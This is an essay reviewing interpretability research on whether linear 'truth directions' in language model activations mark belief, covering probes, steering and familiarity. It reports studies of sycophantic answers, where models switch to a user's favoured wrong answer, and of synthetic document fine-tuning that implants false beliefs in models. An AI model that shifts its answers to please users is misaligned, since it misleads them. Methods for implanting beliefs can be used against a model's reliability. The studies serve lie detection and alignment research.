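*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on statements about much more than cities and numbers. It used true and false examples of five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional (the sentence about Frodo comes from this paper) and ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). Most kinds had about 1,200 examples. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the text.

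Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, and also worked well on the other four. The probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect the lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a case as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer.

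Some of these may not have been lies. A model told that someone with a doctorate in mathematics endorses answer (A) might come to accept it, and then a mark of acceptance should be present on the new answer too. But the failure seems partly due to the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, probes for the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and afterwards they reached only 0.59 and 0.62 respectively.

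A probe trained on all the data together did about as well in each area as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though training on one area may not find it. That conclusion needs care, because a direction can work everywhere without corresponding to any shared mark. Suppose a model records truth about cities only in the first number of an activation and truth about arithmetic only in the second:

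| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, 0) | +1 |
| False, about a city | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| True, about arithmetic | (0, 1) | +1 |
| False, about arithmetic | (0, −1) | −1 |

The direction (1, 1) classifies everything correctly, but it is only the sum of two unrelated codes. A transfer test would show this, because a probe trained on the city statements would give every arithmetic statement a score of 0. Probes did transfer among the five kinds of truth, so those kinds probably share something. They did not transfer to sycophantic lies, so the direction that covers both those lies and the five kinds may be such a sum. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions could be combinations of specific ones.

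They also searched for directions at both ends of the scale. They trained a probe on all the areas, deleted its direction from every activation, and trained another on what remained. Deleting a direction v of length 1 means replacing each activation x by

x′ = x − (x · v)v,

after which every statement scores 0 along v. The first general direction found in this way had an accuracy between 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on lies about insider trading. Once they had deleted the shared directions, they trained probes on single areas and found directions that were accurate there and close to chance elsewhere. The made-up activations for Paris and seven behave similarly. Deleting their third number removes the shared code, but the second number still separates the true Paris sentence from the false one.

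Ying and colleagues therefore propose that truth directions form a spectrum, with general, intermediate and specific ones coexisting in the same model. This reconciles earlier studies that had reached opposite conclusions. Some had inferred from the angles between probes that different tasks had separate truth directions, and here a measurement by Ying and colleagues is useful. For two directions a and b they computed

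similarity(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)],

where Σ is a table of how the numbers in the test activations vary together. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements. It predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect), while the ordinary angle did much worse (0.56). The first result is unsurprising, since a probe that scores statements much as their own probe does will also classify them well. The second shows that directions far apart in angle can still give nearly the same scores, because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of available dimensions.

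None of this settles how general a mark has to be to count as one attitude. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and set no threshold. A mark that covered geography but not arithmetic would be too narrow, since believing a sum is the same attitude as believing a fact about France. A mark can also be too broad. "I told the jury the correct information" doesn't report a fact that the model could know, because there is no particular speaker or jury. Its label indicates that the behaviour is decent. If one direction gives high scores both to this sentence and to a correct statement of water's boiling point, it may mark something closer to "correct" or "approved of" than to "believed".

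The fictional statements raise a similar problem, but a defender of the attitude reading could reply that the model may accept that *in the story* Frodo carried the ring. Scoring "Frodo was a real person" would test this, since that statement should score low if the direction tracks belief about the actual world.

A more useful standard than breadth is whether the rest of the model uses the marked statements in the same way. If two directions feed the same inferences and choices, they encode the same attitude. If one direction affects the output differently depending on the subject, the probe has grouped states that function differently in the model.

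This standard also applies to the work of Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, who asked whether truth might occupy more than one dimension even for simple facts. A cone consists of all the mixtures

v = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero.

A cone built from two directions contains every direction between them. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then searched for perpendicular directions that turned "No" into "Yes" on false statements when added, turned "Yes" into "No" on true ones when deleted, and had little effect on responses to ordinary instructions in either case. To test a cone, they drew 64 random mixtures of its directions and counted how often deleting a mixture made a truthful answer untruthful.

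In Qwen2.5-7B, every answer switched for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, 97% switched with five dimensions. Smaller models supported fewer dimensions, and the rate for Gemma-2-2B fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five.

The attitude reading is compatible with several dimensions if every mixture of them has the same effect, since a mark can be a region rather than a line. The weakness is in the search, because a direction that simply made the model more inclined to write "Yes" would meet all three conditions. Asking "Is it false that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" would help to separate the two possibilities, since more acceptance of the fact should produce "No", while an inclination towards "Yes" should produce "Yes".

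### Whether the model uses the mark

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test of whether a model uses its truth direction. In an earlier swapping experiment, they had found three places where activations influenced the verdict on a statement: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the activations already corresponded to words like "true". For this test, they intervened at the end of the statement, before the model had selected its output word.

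The prompt gave two Spanish vocabulary statements with the correct label, TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement for the model to label. The researchers took a direction from a probe trained on other data, such as the sentences about cities. They scaled it so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe output as the average activation for true statements. Then they added it to the activations of false Spanish statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones.

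They measured the effect through D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements,

effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises D for the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. A value of 0 means that the push had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table gives the results for difference-of-means directions, all tested on the Spanish statements.

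| Direction trained on | 13-billion, false to true | 13-billion, true to false | 70-billion, false to true | 70-billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

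The rows for cities are the best evidence so far for the attitude reading. A direction learned from geography changed the model's verdicts about vocabulary, as we would expect if the direction marks an attitude that can apply to any content.

The fourth row shows that a probe's accuracy is not enough to infer that the model uses the probe's direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on both kinds of comparison was highly accurate on the Spanish statements, but pushing along its direction moved the model's verdict on false statements only a quarter of the way to "true". In the same model, the logistic regression direction for cities had even smaller effects, 0.13 and 0.19, although its accuracy on the Spanish statements was similar.

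The direction in the last row comes from text that has no truth value, in which the final word was either the model's most probable choice or its hundredth most probable. Probes trained on this text were poor at telling true statements from false ones overall, yet the direction had a large effect, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. Truth and probability were strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so the test could hardly distinguish a push towards truth from a push towards plausible wording. The truth directions had larger effects than this one in most comparisons, especially in making the 70-billion-parameter model treat true statements as false, but their advantage was smaller than the figures for cities alone suggest.

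In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on ordinary activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering, or pushing activations along a chosen direction, reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some functionalist theories of belief.

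This is the most direct support for the attitude reading, but two of the criteria support it less than the verdict suggests. Moderate coherence is a weakness because the same mark should not depend on how a sentence is worded. A sum of separate codes can also produce consistency after training on varied data.

Ying and colleagues found a further problem when they tested use and generality together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer exceeded that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one area raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

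So the direction that best fits the idea of a single mark was the one that did not help the model be truthful. Ying and colleagues suspect that it mixes factual truth with whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects are small and concern answers to questions, not verdicts on statements. Still, a probe can find a general direction that the model uses little in choosing its answers.

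### Whether steering changes what the model accepts

An intervention shows that a direction influences the output, but not that the model's opinion of the statement has changed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation of why probes and steering seem to work. For a given question, they add up the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the same answer. "The answer is 12" and a page of working that ends in 12 both count towards 12. They call the total the answer's basin mass and argue that the directions researchers associate with correctness follow this mass.

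A capable model usually gives most of the probability to the correct answer, so Yu, Li and colleagues looked for cases where it did not. They trained one probe on questions where the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one, and another on questions where it favoured the wrong answer. For both probes, they labelled the correct answers as positive. They then used both probes to choose answers to the same new questions, in four models and three sets of questions covering school science, social bias and safety. Their baseline picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. In all twelve combinations, the first probe did better than this baseline and the second did worse than it.

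They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model favoured. On the science questions, such a probe picked the correct answer 78% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the baseline. With Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 83% and 65%.

These results count against the claim that the direction represents truth, but the attitude reading predicts them. If a model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one, it presumably accepts the wrong one, so a direction that marks acceptance should mark the wrong one. A probe trained with the opposite labels would learn that direction backwards. Separating what a model accepts from what it is likely to output requires cases where it has a reason to output something it doesn't accept, and the multiple-choice questions gave the models no such reason.

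The steering result is more damaging. Yu, Li and colleagues averaged the difference between activations for correct and wrong answers, and added this vector while Gemma-3-4B was answering. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already leaned towards, whether correct or wrong. Ying and colleagues had found something similar on factual questions. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the incorrect answer, and the largest effect when it was already confident of the correct one. In these experiments, then, steering amplified the model's existing preference rather than replacing it.

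This objection applies less to Marks and Tegmark's interventions, which did reverse verdicts. Marks and Tegmark changed the activation of one particular statement, which the model then had to judge, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues added the same vector to whatever answer the model was writing. But the verdict was only a choice between the words TRUE and FALSE. Suppose a researcher pushed the activation of "The city of Chicago is in Canada" towards truth and then asked which currency a visitor to Chicago needs. If the model labelled the sentence TRUE but recommended US dollars, the push would have changed its verdict but not its information about where Chicago is.

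A separate difficulty is that the direction in a probe may not be the direction with the causal role. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much of that variation to ignore. With a very large λ, the result is the difference of means. With a smaller λ, the direction tilts away from features that vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering along these directions at strengths that had equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions on neutral sentences changed.

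In all three models tested, the best directions for detecting truthful answers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. When side effects were equal, steering along these directions changed the models' preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means.

This gap is compatible with a single mark of acceptance. When an unrelated feature overlaps with truth, as in the earlier four-point example, the direction that best separates true points from false ones differs from the direction that leads from a false point to its true counterpart. So evidence that the model uses one direction doesn't automatically apply to a lie detector built on the other.

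Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown", a direction derived from questions that the models could not answer correctly. This raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer. Where a correct answer had been within reach, steering produced it in at most 11% of cases, and steering in a random direction did so about as often. The models became more willing to abstain, with little sign that they had recovered the facts.

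### What would make the mark a belief

A general tag that affects a model's answers could still mark an attitude other than belief. It could mark supposition, which a prompt can induce with an instruction to take something for granted. It could also mark a judgment about the text, where the model registers that a sentence belongs with the ones people label correct but doesn't rely on the sentence for anything else. Marks and Tegmark's interventions can't rule this out, because the model's task was to give such a label. Their probes give some reason to doubt it, because the activations separated true from false even when the model received only the statement, with no request to judge it.

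Belief also plays a role in inference. A model that believes Chicago is in Canada should draw conclusions about its currency, its laws and the flag on its city hall without being asked whether that belief is true. Supposing that Chicago is in Canada supports the same conclusions, but only until the supposition ends. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable during a conversation. Some stability seems necessary, since otherwise nothing would distinguish a belief from a premise the model adopted for one paragraph.

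The other part of the role is guiding action together with goals. In the rain example, a model trying to keep someone dry should recommend the umbrella, and one trying to get them wet should advise against it, based on the same belief about umbrellas. If pushing the activation towards truth made the model recommend the umbrella whatever the goal, the direction would work more like a preference for umbrellas.

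This division is easy to see in language agents, which are programs built around a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents whose memories are text files of sentences about what the agent has observed and what it wants. One can predict the agent's behaviour from these sentences, and the paper argues that such an agent has beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Both kinds of sentence are in English, so whether one expresses a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. Likewise, whether a truth direction marks belief depends on how the model uses it.

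It is less clear whether language models themselves have the right dispositions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence about robust dispositions to act inconclusive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more positive about behaviour. It had models screen patients for kidney disease, play the deception game Werewolf and forecast the results of social science experiments, and tested whether their decisions cohered with the beliefs attributed to them. It concludes that, at least in such settings, "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do.

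Combining that kind of test with an intervention would be much more informative than another verdict of TRUE or FALSE. A researcher could push the activation for "this patient has kidney disease" towards truth and see how the model's decision about screening changes. If the direction marks belief, the model should become more likely to choose screening, and the size of the change should depend on what a test costs and how much a missed case would harm the patient.

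## The reading on which the direction registers familiarity

Marks and Tegmark found that a direction learned from probable and improbable text changed a model's verdicts nearly as much as some of their truth directions did. A sceptic could take this as evidence that truth directions have little to do with belief, and that a high score shows only that a sentence resembles text the model has processed before.

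The suggestion is vague, because a sentence can be familiar in several ways. The model may give its wording a high probability. The model may have learned about the people, places or things the sentence names. Or the sentence may match a stored association, because it pairs those things in the way the training text usually did. A sentence that is familiar in one of these ways is usually familiar in the others, but not always.

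| Statement | Likely wording | Known names | Usual pairing | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In France, the city of Paris is | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | no | yes | no | no |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate | no | no | none | neither |

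Researchers made up the two names in the last row. The second row counts as likely wording because, according to Marks and Tegmark, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

### A small model that develops a truth direction

The best argument for the familiarity reading is an account of how a truth direction could arise from stored associations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that classifies the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

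To test the idea, they built a very small language model and gave it texts of four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random.

The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that half the texts are true. A model that can't tell which kind of text it has been given should put about half its probability on the right attribute for x′ and spread the other half over all the attributes. If the text is true, the penalty is 1 bit when it could have been 0. If the text is false, each attribute has only half the probability it should have, which also costs 1 extra bit. A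 model that checks whether y is right for x avoids both costs. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network has one layer, in which each token's activation takes in the average of what the tokens so far contribute. Ravfogel and colleagues found that training settles these contributions into a pattern:

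| Token | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| the capital of France | "next word: Paris" | "France" |
| Paris | "France" | "next word: Paris" |
| Rome | "Italy" | "next word: Rome" |

After "the capital of France, Paris", the subject's and attribute's contributions cancel. After "the capital of France, Rome", four components remain. If they are perpendicular and each has length 1, the leftover has length √4 = 2. More generally, if the subject's two components have strengths α₁ and β₁ and the attribute's have α₂ and β₂, the squared length of the leftover is smaller for a true pair than for a false one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

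This difference in length is not yet a direction, because the leftovers of different false pairs point different ways. It becomes one when the network next divides each activation by its length, as most language models do in some form. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every activation also contains the same component of size 2. In a true text the total length is 2, so this component becomes 2/2 = 1. In a false text the total length is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so it becomes 0.71. A probe along this component can now separate true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, given this pattern of contributions, a linear probe on the activation over y can separate the two with the division but not without it.

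The division also helps the network predict y′. When the network reaches "Churchill's nationality", the component for "British" is larger after a true pair, so it predicts "British" with more confidence. After a false pair, the leftover prediction of "Paris" is as strong as that of "British", so the output is much less certain.

In a version with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, where 99% of the texts were true, the network memorised the right attributes within 1,000 batches of training examples. It developed a truth direction much later, after about 7,500 batches, when a linear probe abruptly began to separate true texts from false ones. A higher share of true texts delayed the direction further, and when every text was true, the network had still not developed one by the end of training. Small transformers trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work,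 also memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later.

In this model, the "right" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training. If most of the training texts had paired "bats" with "blind", the network would have stored that pairing, and the myth would score as true. The direction therefore registers a match with a stored association, which supports the familiarity reading. But the result of comparing the text with the stored association also affects how much the network relies on its memory for the next prediction, so the direction is more than a by-product of familiarity. This use is closer to a judgment about how reliable the text is than to a belief that Paris is the capital of France.

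It is less clear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clusters of falsehoods in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label twice as often as chance would predict. However, the label means that the article presents the event as not having happened. A concert accurately reported as cancelled would get this label, so the result is weak evidence that false assertions cluster.

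Ravfogel and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B is more useful. After false sentences about which languages people speak, the model's probability for the right answer in the next such sentence was about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again. Both results fit the account, but they offer their small network as a proof of concept and expect that the mechanism in real models may differ.

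### Whether likelihood explains the score

If the direction registered only how likely the wording is, probes would fail where truth and likelihood differ. In LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log-probability correlates with its truth at r = 0.85 for the sentences about cities, but at −0.63 for the same sentences with "not" and −0.89 for sentences about Spanish vocabulary with "not". In the two sets with "not", the false statements are usually more likely than the true ones.

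Marks and Tegmark used these sets as a control. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did well on Spanish statements without negation, where truth and likelihood are positively correlated, but worse than chance on some of the sets where they are negatively correlated. Adding city sentences with "not" to the training set made truth probes more accurate mainly on the negated Spanish statements. A probe that followed likelihood would get most of those statements wrong. They conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

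The control also weakens the simplest version of the association account. Marks and Tegmark suggest that middle-sized models may represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, more readily than truth. A probe that registered only this link would give the same score to "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on plain city sentences may do this, which would explain why adding sentences with "not" to the training set helped. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence has to rely on something else. Both kinds of direction seem to exist, and the training data determine which one the probe finds. The control also matters for lie detectors, because a lie is often less probable as text than the truth.

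### Unfamiliar wording

The most direct evidence for the familiarity reading comes from changing how a statement looks while keeping its meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typing errors and stray punctuation to true and false statements, put them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity,

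PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the token at position i. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. They checked this measure against the public training data of one family of models, OLMo, and found that sentences with higher perplexity did contain rarer sequences of words.

Most studies train a probe on ordinary sentences and test it on altered ones, so a failure might only mean that the probe doesn't fit the altered sentences. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on unaltered simple statements and fell steadily as perplexity rose. It also fell for all four collections of statements and most of the models, including on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. This supports the familiarity reading,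 because the separation between true and false statements had itself shrunk.

Part of the fall may be due to poor comprehension. Typing errors make a sentence harder to understand, and a model can't accept or reject a statement it hasn't understood. Haller and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each statement was true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of these answers fell faster than that of the probes, which suggests that the model was losing the ability to judge the statements. The results for the largest Llama model point the other way. Its answers held up slightly better than those of the smaller models, but its probes became much less reliable. This suggests that the activation at the end of a sentence can stop indicating whether the sentence is true even when the model could still judge it if asked.

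Two other results fit badly with the idea that likelihood is what matters. Translation barely changed perplexity but damaged the separation more than changes that raised perplexity. Topics with more familiar wording were also not more robust. Small changes made truth hard to read on questions about American history, while electrical engineering held up better despite starting with higher perplexity. Even so, the results show that a low score on an oddly worded statement is poor evidence that the model rejects it.

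Popular myths provide the opposite test because they are familiar but false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Models of that period repeated familiar errors, but when Haller and colleagues used the same questions in 2025, their probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The probe's training answers came from the same collection, so it may have relied partly on how the true answers were phrased. Still, if activations registered only how common a claim is, the myths should have been much harder to separate from the truth.

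Falsehoods in many datasets are also implausible, so familiarity can help a probe separate them from truths. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) constructed more plausible falsehoods in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and found that the earlier results held only in part. Probes also transferred poorly to text the models had written.

### Statements the model has to work out

A model can recall that Munich is in Germany, but it has to work out how many of five cities are. If truth directions depend on stored associations, they should separate true statements from false ones in the first case but not in the second. Poulis and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their hardest factual tasks included "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Their arithmetic tasks used equations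 with one, two or three operations, and the false answers were off by at most ten so that they did not look absurd.

The directions behaved as the familiarity reading predicts over much of the range of tasks. A probe trained on single facts about cities transferred well to negated facts and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to counting over five cities. Probes trained on slightly harder tasks also transferred poorly. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on two-step equations stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones.

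A probe trained on one-step equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred to the factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. Few of these equations are common phrases, and they share no names with sentences about cities. A defender of the familiarity reading could reply that the model works out 52, so the statement matches its expectation, just as "France" does after "Paris is in". This explains the transfer, but familiarity then means a match with whatever the model works out, rather than with text it has seen. That is very close to what the attitude reading means by acceptance.

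The failures on harder tasks don't clearly support familiarity either. Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters and did not measure whether these models could solve the tasks. A model that had not finished counting the German cities by the end of the sentence would not yet have accepted or rejected the statement, so a direction that registers acceptance would fail there too. It would help to know whether probes fail on equations that the model can check correctly in a single pass.

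Poulis and colleagues also found that putting a question before the statement can improve transfer. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the probe trained on one-step equations reached an average AUROC of 1.00 on the factual statements. The probe trained on two-step equations, which had transferred weakly without the question, reached 0.96. The question calls for an evaluation of the statement but does not make the names or their pairing any more familiar.

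### Names the model has never met

Statements about things that don't exist separate familiarity from truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, generated names for cities, drugs, diseases and everyday words that appear neither in the real world nor in fiction. They used the names in sentences such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" and labelled the sentences "neither", because no model could have learned anything about the things named.

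They then trained three common kinds of probe on only true and false statements and let each one abstain. They used held-out examples to determine which scores were typical of true statements and which of false ones, and counted a statement as "neither" if it did not clearly belong to one group. Across 16 models, these probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false.

This is a problem for every simple reading. If the score measured familiarity with the names, the invented statements should have been at the bottom of the scale with the false ones. If it measured acceptance, they should have been near the middle, because a model has no reason to accept or reject a claim about Staakess. The probes seem to have learned to separate two groups without any information about a third. A probe returns a number for any input, even one the model has formed no judgment about.

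Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three probes, one each to pick out true, false and invented statements from the rest, and combined the results. Their method searches the activations of all the tokens in a statement for the few that carry the signal. It classified the statements much better than the two-way probes and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were related but not exact opposites.

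The result shows that models represent something about invented names apart from the difference between true and false. This could be suspended judgment, a third attitude, but it could also be unfamiliarity with the name or a response to odd spelling. If it is unfamiliarity, then models have a separate signal for familiarity, which makes it less plausible that the truth direction registers only familiarity.

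Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities further by comparing fictional names with invented ones. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a cartoon that probably appeared in the model's training data. The names in "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian" are new to the model, although their letter pairs resemble those of fictional names. They tested 21 models to see how easily each kind of statement could disturb a model's judgments about real facts.

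In one test, the prompt began with 100 fictional or invented statements for the model to treat as true, followed by a statement that is true in the real world for it to judge. Models withdrew a verdict of "true" much more often after invented statements than after fictional ones. For cities, the median share of withdrawn verdicts was 0.51 to 0.53 with invented statements, depending on how the names were made, and 0.27 with fictional ones. The true statements affected often involved rare or technical words, such as "nard" or "ptomaine".

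In the other test, Dies and colleagues retrained the probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8% of the real truths lost their label in any subject, and fewer than 2% did for cities. We can infer little from this small effect about what the direction represents, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can often fit some extra statements without reclassifying many of the old ones. The test also differs from the prompt test, since the prompt changes the activations, while retraining leaves them as they were and changes only the labels. The results therefore give little support to the interpretation that familiarity affects a model's answers but hardly affects its internal representation of truth.

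### Models trained on invented worlds

In all these experiments, researchers had to estimate what a model's training data contained. They can instead control this by training a model further on documents they have written, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) made four collections of documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, about how people use AI chatbots. The collections described the same 1,625 situations but gave users different motives. In one, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The other two described people who pursued legitimate goals of their own or just wanted to finish a task. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of the model Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 documents from each collection.

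They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using sentences about cities and Spanish words with and without "not", and then applied it to the trained copies. Each copy gave higher scores to claims from its own documents than to claims from the other collections. This effect was robust to negation, which indicates that denying a claim from a copy's own documents lowers the score. Familiarity with the people and motives in a claim cannot explain the difference, because the negated claim mentions them too. Likelihood is also a weaker explanation, since the direction was fitted on both plain and negated sentences, and a true negated sentence tends to be less likely than a false one.

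The copies also acted on the claims. In a trust game, a copy trained on exploitative users received a record of another player who had kept almost everything in earlier rounds. It sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 when the player was a person, and $7.19 when a random device had produced the same record. The direction rose along with a change in behaviour, as the attitude reading predicts. But the training had also repeated the claims thousands of times, so the experiment can't separate acceptance from exposure.

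Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined the same technique with 24 specific false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league, and some contradicted basic science, such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". For each fact, they trained a copy of Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 documents that presupposed it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then used a probe trained on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge. For most kinds of fact, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the claims that most blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, even though 40,000 training documents had presupposed each of them. This counts against the view that the direction registers only exposure, although the inverse square law is also very familiar from ordinary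 training.

A system prompt that argued for the false fact also raised the probe's score, without any training. When a second model pointed out contradictions, the prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it. A claim can therefore score high even if the model readily gives it up when challenged.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to pick out the false ones. They used the implanted true facts to rule out probes that merely detected synthetic documents. Such a probe could identify most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. One of the features it used was "normalness", which is active on text that is statistically ordinary or culturally conservative. The training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages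 did, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. This probe, trained to find truth, did use a kind of familiarity, though that was not enough to explain the results of their ordinary truth probe.

### Repetition, denial and acceptance

Training a model on documents that repeat a claim while denying it would increase its exposure to the claim without giving it a reason to accept it. Slocum and colleagues used similar documents. They began each one with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, the warning also identified the false parts. When asked, the models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet after training on them, the models gave answers in line with the false claims, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

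People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiarity is one of the things that lead people to believe a claim. It would be strange to conclude instead that people have no beliefs, only feelings of familiarity.

The same could be true of language models. The familiarity reading would then describe what causes the mark, while the attitude reading would describe its effects. In the network of Ravfogel and colleagues, a match with stored associations produces the signal, which then affects how confidently the network predicts what follows. Similarly, repeated exposure might lead a model to accept a claim, and the truth direction might register the acceptance. Distinguishing this from the plain familiarity reading would require a case where a claim is familiar but not accepted,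 or accepted but not familiar.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, may have found a case where a model accepts claims without having seen them repeated. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a special tag before its documents. They then gave the model false facts that had never appeared in its training, in the same tag. On simple questions, it treated these as true without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training.

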